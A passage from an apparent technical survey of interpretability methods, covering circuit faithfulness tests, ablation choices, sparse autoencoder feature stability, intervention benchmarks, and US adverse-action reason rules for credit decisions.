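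The omission shows that the explanations were incomplete, but not whether the expert's opinion influenced how the model wrote them. To find out, a researcher can look for a direction in the activations that represents the planted answer, change it, and see whether the explanation shifts. Eftekharizadeh argues that a shift is not enough, because many changes to an activation would have some effect. He requires a comparison with a control that the researcher builds in the same way but without the identity of the cause:

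specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(control intervention)

In his strongest case, the direction predicted the planted answer very accurately, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction of similar geometry, which would normally count as good evidence. But he also built a direction by the same procedure after shuffling the labels recording which answer he had planted, and changing that direction produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the shift therefore had nothing to do with which answer the expert had named.

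None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth did on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh does not treat the result as conclusive. He also stresses that a failed test means only "not established", because the cause could have acted through a part of the network he did not change.

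## Do verdicts on circuits change between components, connections and features?

Researchers who want to explain a whole behaviour look for every part of the network that contributes to it, because a cause may act through a part that a test leaves unchanged. They then test this circuit by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The verdict depends on whether they ablate components or connections. Switching to connections has raised the score of one well-known circuit and lowered the scores of others, in one case by 85 percentage points. The value used to replace the ablated parts can matter just as much. Very different circuits can also pass the same test.

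### Measuring what a circuit preserves

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on this prompt but replace all values outside the circuit. The new values are usually averages, or come from a prompt with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no single right answer. The score is

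logit difference recovered = 100 × (F(Mary) − F(John)) / (M(Mary) − M(John))

where M stands for the full model's logits and F for the logits after ablation. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 and the circuit alone prefers it by 3, the circuit recovers 75 per cent. The score rises above 100 per cent if the circuit's preference is stronger than the model's, and it falls below zero if the circuit prefers "John".

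Before comparing a circuit's performance with the model's, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, subtract a baseline from both, as Marks and colleagues did for feature circuits. Their baseline is the model's performance on the changed prompts. This keeps a circuit from getting credit for a preference the model would have anyway. In the task with the two names, the baseline is close to zero, so subtracting it makes little difference. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges.

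### Nodes, edges and paths

In GPT-2 Small, the model that most of these studies use, the nodes are usually 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, and every term in such a sum is an edge. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 of them. To ablate edges, a tester sets the input to each node v to

Σ [i · z + (1 − i) · z′]

with one term for each edge leading to v. The sending node's output is z in the current run and z′ on the changed prompt, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Ablating a node changes all its outgoing edges at once.

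Node and edge tests can disagree about the same circuit. Suppose node A adds 3 directly to the preference for "Mary". Node S receives 2 from node B, subtracts the 3 it receives from A, and adds the result, −1, to the preference. The full preference is 3 − 1 = 2. A proposed circuit includes all three nodes and every edge except the one from A to S. Because no node is left out, a node test ablates nothing and the circuit scores 100 per cent. An edge test that replaces the value of the missing edge with zero makes S add 2 instead of −1, so the preference becomes 5 and the score is 250 per cent.

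If S had added its two inputs, the full preference would have been 3 + 5 = 8, and the edge test would have left 3 + 2 = 5, or 62.5 per cent. The node test would still have given 100 per cent, because it can't detect a missing connection between nodes that are both in the circuit. An edge test can, and the score may then be too high or too low.

Paths are a finer unit than edges. Ablating the edge from A to S affects everything that S influences, whereas a path test could remove A's influence only along the route from A through S to the output, leaving it intact where S passes it to another node. Testing paths is difficult because there are so many. In each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about 10^17 paths in all.

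The best-known path test is causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about what each node does. For example, if a node is said to detect even numbers, replacing its value with one from a different even input should leave the output the same. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for their sparse models. In early results, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy, and they describe their circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

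Tests also differ in how they treat token positions. A language model runs every component at every position in the prompt, so a tester can treat an attention head as one unit across the whole prompt or as a separate unit at each token. Some circuits include a head only at specific positions, such as the second "John".

### The published circuit for the two names

Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small by hand. They specified the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes, replacing their activations with averages. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different ablation choices.

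When they ablated edges at the specified positions, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. This version worried them most because it matches the published claim most closely. A score that high means the circuit omits something that normally weakens the model's preference for the right name. Scores were consistently lower when they ablated at every position instead. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

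Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The circuit did better on prompts that begin with the giver's name, like the one about John and Mary, than on prompts that begin with the recipient's.

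The score also depended on whether researchers averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

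*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, calls circuit faithfulness "notoriously fragile". It computes faithfulness separately for each prompt, as the MIB benchmark does, and also reports results from an older formula as a check.

### A program whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a short program. At each position in a string of letters, the transformer outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

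The edge from the input to the attention head in the second layer carries both letters and positions, but the program uses only the positions. If a tester replaces the value on this edge with its value from another string, the letters change but the positions don't, because the third letter is still third. The output stays the same, so the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the tester uses zero instead, the positions are lost and the output is wrong, so the edge does count. The verdict changes even though both tests use the same program, network and unit.

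Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Someone who counts working out the positions as part of the task should use zero, while someone who takes the positions for granted should use values from other strings. Similarly, in the John and Mary example, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model predict a name, while mean ablation tests for a circuit that picks the right name given that the model will output one.

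This affected an earlier comparison of search algorithms. Arthur Conmy and colleagues scored three algorithms against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although all three used or approximated replacement with values from other inputs. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that this kind of replacement requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

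The unit also mattered in Miller and colleagues' comparison. Two of the algorithms had originally ranked nodes, and Conmy and colleagues had converted the results to edges by including every edge between two important nodes, even if the edge itself was unimportant. Miller and colleagues therefore changed both algorithms to rank edges before running the comparison.

### Separating the unit from the replacement value

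To isolate the effect of the unit, a tester has to keep the replacement value fixed. Miller and colleagues' results on two circuits show that changing the unit can raise or lower the score. With averages as replacement values, moving from nodes to edges raised the score of the circuit for the two names. With values from other prompts, the same move lowered the score of a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions, enough that its discoverers might have trusted it significantly less. Testing edges with averages would instead have made that circuit look better than the published test did.

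Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make a larger comparison with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each input consisted of five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to output the target. The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran the search separately on four groups of words, from rare to common, and on a mixture, then kept the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five kinds of input.

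They tested this shared core in two ways, both of which used values from other prompts as replacements. One test kept only the chosen edges. The other kept every output of any component with at least one chosen edge, which is close to a node test. Accuracy was higher in the second test for every model, by 22 percentage points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was 12 per cent with only its own edges and about 97 per cent with all the outputs of its components. A researcher who ran only the second test would have thought the core was nearly complete.

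Makou and colleagues also kept the edges fixed and changed the replacement value. With values from other prompts, the complete circuits in the four larger models were 88 to 96 per cent accurate. With averages, accuracy across the five models ranged from 14 to 68 per cent, and with zero it fell to near chance in the three largest. The search had used values from other prompts, so it could drop edges that carry the same information in every prompt, like the edge that carries positions in the compiled program. Changing either the unit or the replacement value can therefore turn a pass into a failure, even when the other stays the same.

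Newer model families show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and tests all its circuits with interchange interventions. Under mean ablation, its circuits for Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that survived a change of replacement value generally kept most of the network's connections. This fits with sensitivity growing as more connections are ablated, which is awkward because researchers want small circuits.

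The pass threshold can also change a verdict. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the size of the circuit for the task with the two names in an ordinarily trained model and in one trained on inputs designed to cause errors. The ordinary model does better on the area under the curve of score against circuit size, but the other model needs substantially fewer edges to recover 90 or 95 per cent of the behaviour.

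### Circuits made of features

Circuits made of SAE features are easier to read than circuits made of attention heads, but a list of features short enough to read may leave out much of the computation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies sentences that are ambiguous partway through. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which would make the bill the object of "signed", or with "was", which would make it the subject of a new clause. Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was".

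They kept the features with the largest estimated effects on the model's choice and labelled them by hand. They scored the circuits with the formula Marks and colleagues used, in which 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's full preference.

| Model and sentence type | Features in the circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia 70M, "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
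| Gemma 2 2B, "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B, "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

The scoring was generous, because Hanna and Mueller counted every feature in the earliest layers as part of the circuit. They think the score of 3.48 probably arose because the circuit omits many features that push the other way, as the missing edge did in the example with nodes A and S. Lowering the threshold for including features moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 1. The score came close to 1 only with many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, which is too many to label by hand.

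The labelled features still passed a different test. In Pythia, Hanna and Mueller switched on the features that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and adjusted those that mark the ends of clauses. The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of this type. The features therefore influence how the model reads the sentence, which is all Hanna and Mueller claim, but they are far from a complete account of how it does so.

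These scores can't show whether features are better or worse units than attention heads, because the tasks and replacement values also differ from those in the other studies.

### Different circuits that pass the same test

Several circuits may pass the same test even after a researcher has fixed the unit, the replacement value and the pass mark. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Many different circuits in this network reproduced its outputs without error, and for each of those circuits, several assignments of logical steps to neurons fitted equally well.

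Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always single out one explanation, because two circuits can be equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. The circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B each reproduce the output perfectly, and both have one node.

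Changing single nodes in the full network does settle this case. If the input is on and the tester switches A off, the output stays on because of B, but the circuit with only A predicts that it goes off. If the input is off and the tester switches A on, the output comes on, but the circuit with only B predicts no change. Only the larger circuit, which includes both nodes, predicts every result correctly.

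Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the task with the two names. Their search penalised edges from circuits it had already found and used zero as the replacement value. Two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of all the edges in either, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy but had only 11 edges in common.

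Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many separate mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Some of their other results suggest that the circuits are less separate than the overlap implies, and that they mostly depend on the same three edges although they differ in hundreds of others. The 11 common edges alone were more than 90 per cent accurate, and three of them alone were 86.7 per cent accurate. Those three form a single chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. When Chen and colleagues removed this chain from the circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give.

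The chain isn't indispensable either. Removing any one of its three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. Testing one edge at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately, they found sparse circuits that worked without the chain. Whether the chain is necessary therefore depends on whether the two kinds of prompt count as a single task.

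The number of passing circuits also depends on how strict the test is, and choosing between two names is a weak test. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 per cent of their edges when they only had to give the right answer, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The overlap also depended on the replacement value. Chen and colleagues varied the order in which ACDC considered the attention heads, which should make no difference. The resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 edges with interchange interventions, and 302 of 6,951 with zero ablation.

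Makou and colleagues found similar variation without searching for it. When they ran ACDC three times on the same kind of input in their largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. Circuits for rare and common words also differed, but the edges that appeared for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups nearly as much. In the four larger models, edges that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of input recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. In both studies, the circuits combined a small set of recurring edges, which accounted for most of their performance, with many others that the search could replace with different edges.

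To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The parts specific to one rule's circuit did not help with the other rule, so the method does distinguish separate mechanisms when they exist.

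A circuit can also pass a test for a task other than the one it was found for. *GKnow* (2026) searched for circuits in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. A circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher at predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is specific to the behaviour it is named after.

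All the repeated searches described here used neurons, heads, MLPs or the edges between them. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features vary in the same way.

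## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders stable enough to serve as units?

A circuit made of SAE features can be no more repeatable than the features, and these vary a good deal. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found only about 30 per cent of features shared between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. This is evidence against the idea that networks have their own units, or at least against autoencoders as a way of finding them. If networks have their own units, changing one should also have the effect its label implies. That has held for some carefully studied features, but SAE features in general have done no better than neurons on this test.

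### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder will have, and that choice affects what the features mean. In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger autoencoder replace one broad feature in a smaller one. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. In a larger autoencoder it split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

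Feature splitting alone doesn't contradict the view that networks have their own units, since a network could represent both base64 and its varieties. But ablating the feature for digits in base64 tests a narrower claim than ablating the original base64 feature.

In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in certain cases because a more specific feature represents the general concept in its place. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for chemical elements and another for gold. Let the model's activation for "gold" be e + g, where e is a direction shared by all elements and g is a direction specific to gold, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the autoencoder uses a separate feature for each direction, their strengths add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between e and g reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises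 the total strength, so it favours the single feature, and the feature for chemical elements stays inactive on gold.

A tester who ablates the element feature in a sentence about gold will therefore see no change. They might conclude that the model did not use the fact that gold is an element, although e is still present in the activation as part of the gold feature.

### Whether a larger autoencoder finds the true set

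*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these faults are limited to small autoencoders and a large enough one would find the true features. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into smaller ones.

One test of completeness adds features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilds activations more accurately, the added feature supplied missing information. If it does worse, it is representing the same information twice, and the new feature can replace its old counterparts. The test was run on eight autoencoders for one stage of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

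Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smallest autoencoder's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger autoencoder's errors were 2.52 and 2.23. The smallest autoencoder was evidently missing some information, not just dividing the same information differently. Average error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so there was no sign that the set of features became complete at any size.

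Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder described each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

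The sparsity penalty helps explain why large autoencoders learn such combinations. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine features can give every combination its own, so only one is active at a time.

The evidence on completeness is stronger than the evidence on atomicity. The second autoencoder captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Writing a direction as a sum of parts also doesn't show that the network computes with those parts. A model could store Einstein as a single item whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germany. Testing this would require changing the parts and observing how the model's output changes.

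Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. Kenny Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders as useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. Researchers can form a hypothesis from a feature even if another autoencoder would not contain it.

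### Atomic for the purpose of an explanation

Zhang and Wang object that researchers have demanded properties such as uniqueness and atomicity without deciding what features are for. They propose that features should serve as the basic terms of an explanation. They call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns importance to it directly, "without further decomposition within the chosen explanatory interface". An "Einstein" feature could therefore be atomic in an explanation whose smallest units are people, even if its direction can be broken down.

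They derive five requirements from this purpose. Each feature should stand for one concept, no two features should stand for the same concept, the features should cover all the relevant concepts, none should go unused, and only a few should be active on any input. The first two are the hardest to measure for a whole autoencoder, because a simple average gives a rarely used feature as much weight as one that contributes to almost every activation. Zhang and Wang therefore calculate each feature's dominance, its share of the total strength on an input:

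dominance of feature i = |fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + … )

They then compared the quarter of features with the highest average dominance to the rest, in more than 600 autoencoders. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. It ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the dominant features and 64.1 per cent for the rest, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing.

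Zhang and Wang conclude that many autoencoders look better than they are, because the features that contribute most are the least likely to have a single meaning. The difference between dominant and less dominant features is real but small. It appeared in 65 per cent of the autoencoders and was not significant in two of the seven designs. It also appeared in autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model had to act as judge. For someone using features as intervention units, the overall error rate may matter more than this difference. Even for the less dominant features, a description failed to predict the order of three texts more than a third of the time.

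The results on duplication are clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical. In the median autoencoder, dominant features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Some of these partners split a single effect across different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, but they were active together at only 7. Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active. The additions raised the logit of the token "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and they changed the output in nearly the same direction. An explanation using these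 features could therefore give different causes for "the" and "whose" even when the model's later stages respond in the same way.

### Matching features to a known variable

Zhang and Wang note that their five requirements are not enough to show that a feature is causally useful. Researchers usually find features by observing which texts activate them, and then use them for interventions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that a feature with a stronger observational score need not have a larger effect when someone changes it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how, in a toy network whose true features are known, an autoencoder's direction can match a true feature but never become active when that feature is present. Ablating the direction then has no effect.

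The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) compares kinds of unit by the effects of intervening on them. A researcher proposes that certain units in a model encode a variable, such as the carry digit in an addition. The benchmark then performs interchange interventions on those units and counts how often the model gives the answer that the variable's new value implies.

For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a tester copies the values of the proposed units from the second sum into the first, and those units represent only the carried 1, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. If the units also represent the digits, the answer will probably be something else.

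For both neurons and SAE features, the benchmark uses a search procedure that learns from examples which ones to swap, without relying on the labels. Distributed alignment search, which rotates activations, instead learns new directions for the variable. As a baseline, the benchmark also swaps the whole activation. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

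| Variable | Learned directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the right answer | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Carried 1 in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

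Swapping the whole activation does badly because it changes too much. In half of the questions about cities, the answer should stay the same. For instance, changing the city's continent should not affect what the model says about the city's language.

SAE features had a lower average score than neurons in all 16 comparisons that *MIB* reports for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although some of the differences were only a point or two. At each method's best layer, the gap was often smaller, and SAE features occasionally scored a point higher. Like Marks and colleagues, *MIB* used a weaker choice of neurons than the one Arora and colleagues later found.

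Learned directions did best in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The comparisons were uneven because only this method could use the correct answers to build its units, and *MIB* treats the scores of learned directions as a target for methods that find units without that help. A search procedure did pick the best SAE features by their effects, so an auditor who chose features by their labels alone would probably do worse. The models may not represent the carried 1 at all, which could also explain the low scores for that variable.

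Later entries have raised the top scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. On Llama, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the scores for continent, country and language to 84, 70 and 72. Nobody entered a method based on SAE features. Arad and colleagues caution that, as Sutter and colleagues showed, non-linear maps can appear to find variables that a model doesn't have, so the higher scores need further checks.

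*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that, like an autoencoder, finds its units without being told which variable to look for. It uses the activations' local geometry to divide them into regions, instead of relying on a single list of directions. On the benchmark's questions about cities and multiple-choice answers, it consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and often rivalled the supervised ones. SAE features may therefore perform poorly because of how autoencoders divide activations, rather than because of a general limit on searching without labels.

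### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

A method that learns a direction by searching for one with the right effect may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A subspace here is one direction in an activation, or several taken together.

Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The output equals the second number, and no later step uses the first. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected, because it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant, because it determines the output but is 0 on both prompts.

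Now consider the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The part of A's activation that lies along this diagonal is (½, ½), and the corresponding part of B's is (−½, −½). To copy this part from A into B, the tester subtracts B's part and adds A's:

(−1, 0) − (−½, −½) + (½, ½) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although neither number could have produced this change if the tester had copied it alone.

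| Copied from A into B | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Part along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Part along the opposite diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal passes the intervention test because the first number differs between the prompts and the second influences the output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model doing the task with the two names. It appeared to carry the position of the names, but it lay in an MLP that contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that MLPs are especially prone to this problem because many directions in an MLP's long list of internal numbers have no effect on its output.

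Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a result need not be an illusion. In the example, the two diagonals have effects of +1 and −1, so the algebra also allows us to say that both carry the difference between the prompts and that their effects cancel, as the salary and the debt did in the loan example. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but consider it implausible, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

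Some loan applicants have a large salary and no debt, so the two effects sometimes occur separately. But in the two-number example, the diagonals always change together unless a tester intervenes. The disagreement therefore seems to be about whether a cause must be able to act separately on real inputs. Someone who thinks it must will call the result an illusion, while someone who asks only what would happen under an intervention can accept it.

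Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, answer the narrower question of when part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that when an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the parts' effects add up to the effect of the whole, at least approximately for small changes. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the table, the two diagonals' effects of 1 and −1 add up to the whole activation's effect of 0.

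Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how often training produces such excesses. On film reviews, a direction learned by distributed alignment search in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as copying the whole activation just before the output did. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect without limit. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. A larger effect is therefore not by itself evidence that a direction represents a variable more cleanly.

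The finding suggests a simple test, which is to compare a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying the whole activation involves no training and shows what the network itself produces at that point. The comparison doesn't settle whether a direction with a smaller effect is the one the network uses. It also doesn't show that the learned directions in *MIB* lead because their effects are inflated, since the questions about cities also penalise changes that should not have happened. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find another direction for the position of the names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism.

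### Texas, California and the evidence from reconstruction

The best-known case of features behaving as labelled comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2025 they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to the answer. It showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes these results.

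The label implied a specific prediction that could have failed. If the feature had responded only to the word "Dallas", or to American places in general, there would have been no reason to expect "Sacramento". The prediction was also about an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that imitates the model's computation instead of just rebuilding its activations. An attribution graph therefore mainly describes the imitation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the experiment partly checks whether the imitation is accurate. The check is only partial because the features that the researchers changed still belonged to the transcoder. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, which limits how many cases researchers can check.

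Reconstruction is much easier to measure but is weaker evidence. Šekrst and Geld discuss natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. One adapted copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

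A good score shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. If the first copy always used the word "Paris" for activations that represent Texas, the second could learn the code and reconstruct those activations very accurately. Training discourages private codes by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising departures from that style, but a description in readable English can still be false.

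The same limitation applies to SAE features, whose labels play no part in training. To test a description, a researcher has to change what it describes. In one Anthropic experiment, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. This supports the claim that the activation influenced the rhyme. However, Šekrst and Geld argue that in similar cases the added difference may act more like a new instruction than a change to an existing plan.

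### Faithfulness verdicts stated in features

The Texas experiment showed that changing a particular direction in a particular way turned "Austin" into "Sacramento", and this remains true even if another autoencoder divides the activation differently. The instability does undermine the further claim that the Texas feature is one of the network's own units. To support that claim, repeated searches would need to find the same feature, with the same effect each time.

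Claims that something played no part are much less secure. Suppose two autoencoders describe the same loan model, and both are used to test an explanation of how it rated one application from a retired teacher. The smaller autoencoder has a feature for old age, which is active on the application. The larger one also has a feature for retired teachers, which has absorbed the information about age, so its old-age feature is inactive. An explanation that omits age would fail an ablation test with the smaller autoencoder, because removing the old-age feature would change the rating. The same explanation would pass with the larger one, because removing a feature that is already inactive changes nothing.

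Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information until the tester has also looked for it in related features and in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. One way to do this is to change every sign of age in the application and see whether the rating moves. If it does, age affects the rating even though the second autoencoder's old-age feature does not.

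## Is there a principled way to choose the unit for an audit?

Someone who changes every sign of age in a loan application has chosen to test age rather than a birth year or an SAE feature. Auditors need a rule for making this choice that doesn't depend on which answer they or the lender would prefer. There are several candidate rules, and American credit law is a good place to try them out because lenders have to give reasons and the regulator has published guidance on what counts as one.

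### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" or say that the applicant can ask for them. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, and Regulation B implements it. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty is meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes in their records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which lists helpful reasons such as a recent change of employment.

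The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can cite only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out any that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile". But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

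Regulation B also bars lenders from giving applicants only the coarsest possible reason, that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The bankers' forum thread *reg b adverse action* quotes the passage.

These duties still apply to machine learning. Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB confirmed this in a 2022 circular, and that withdrawing the circular in 2025 did not change the underlying law. A 2026 rule removed the part of Regulation B on practices with discriminatory effects but kept the duty to give reasons.

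### How a bank ranks its reasons

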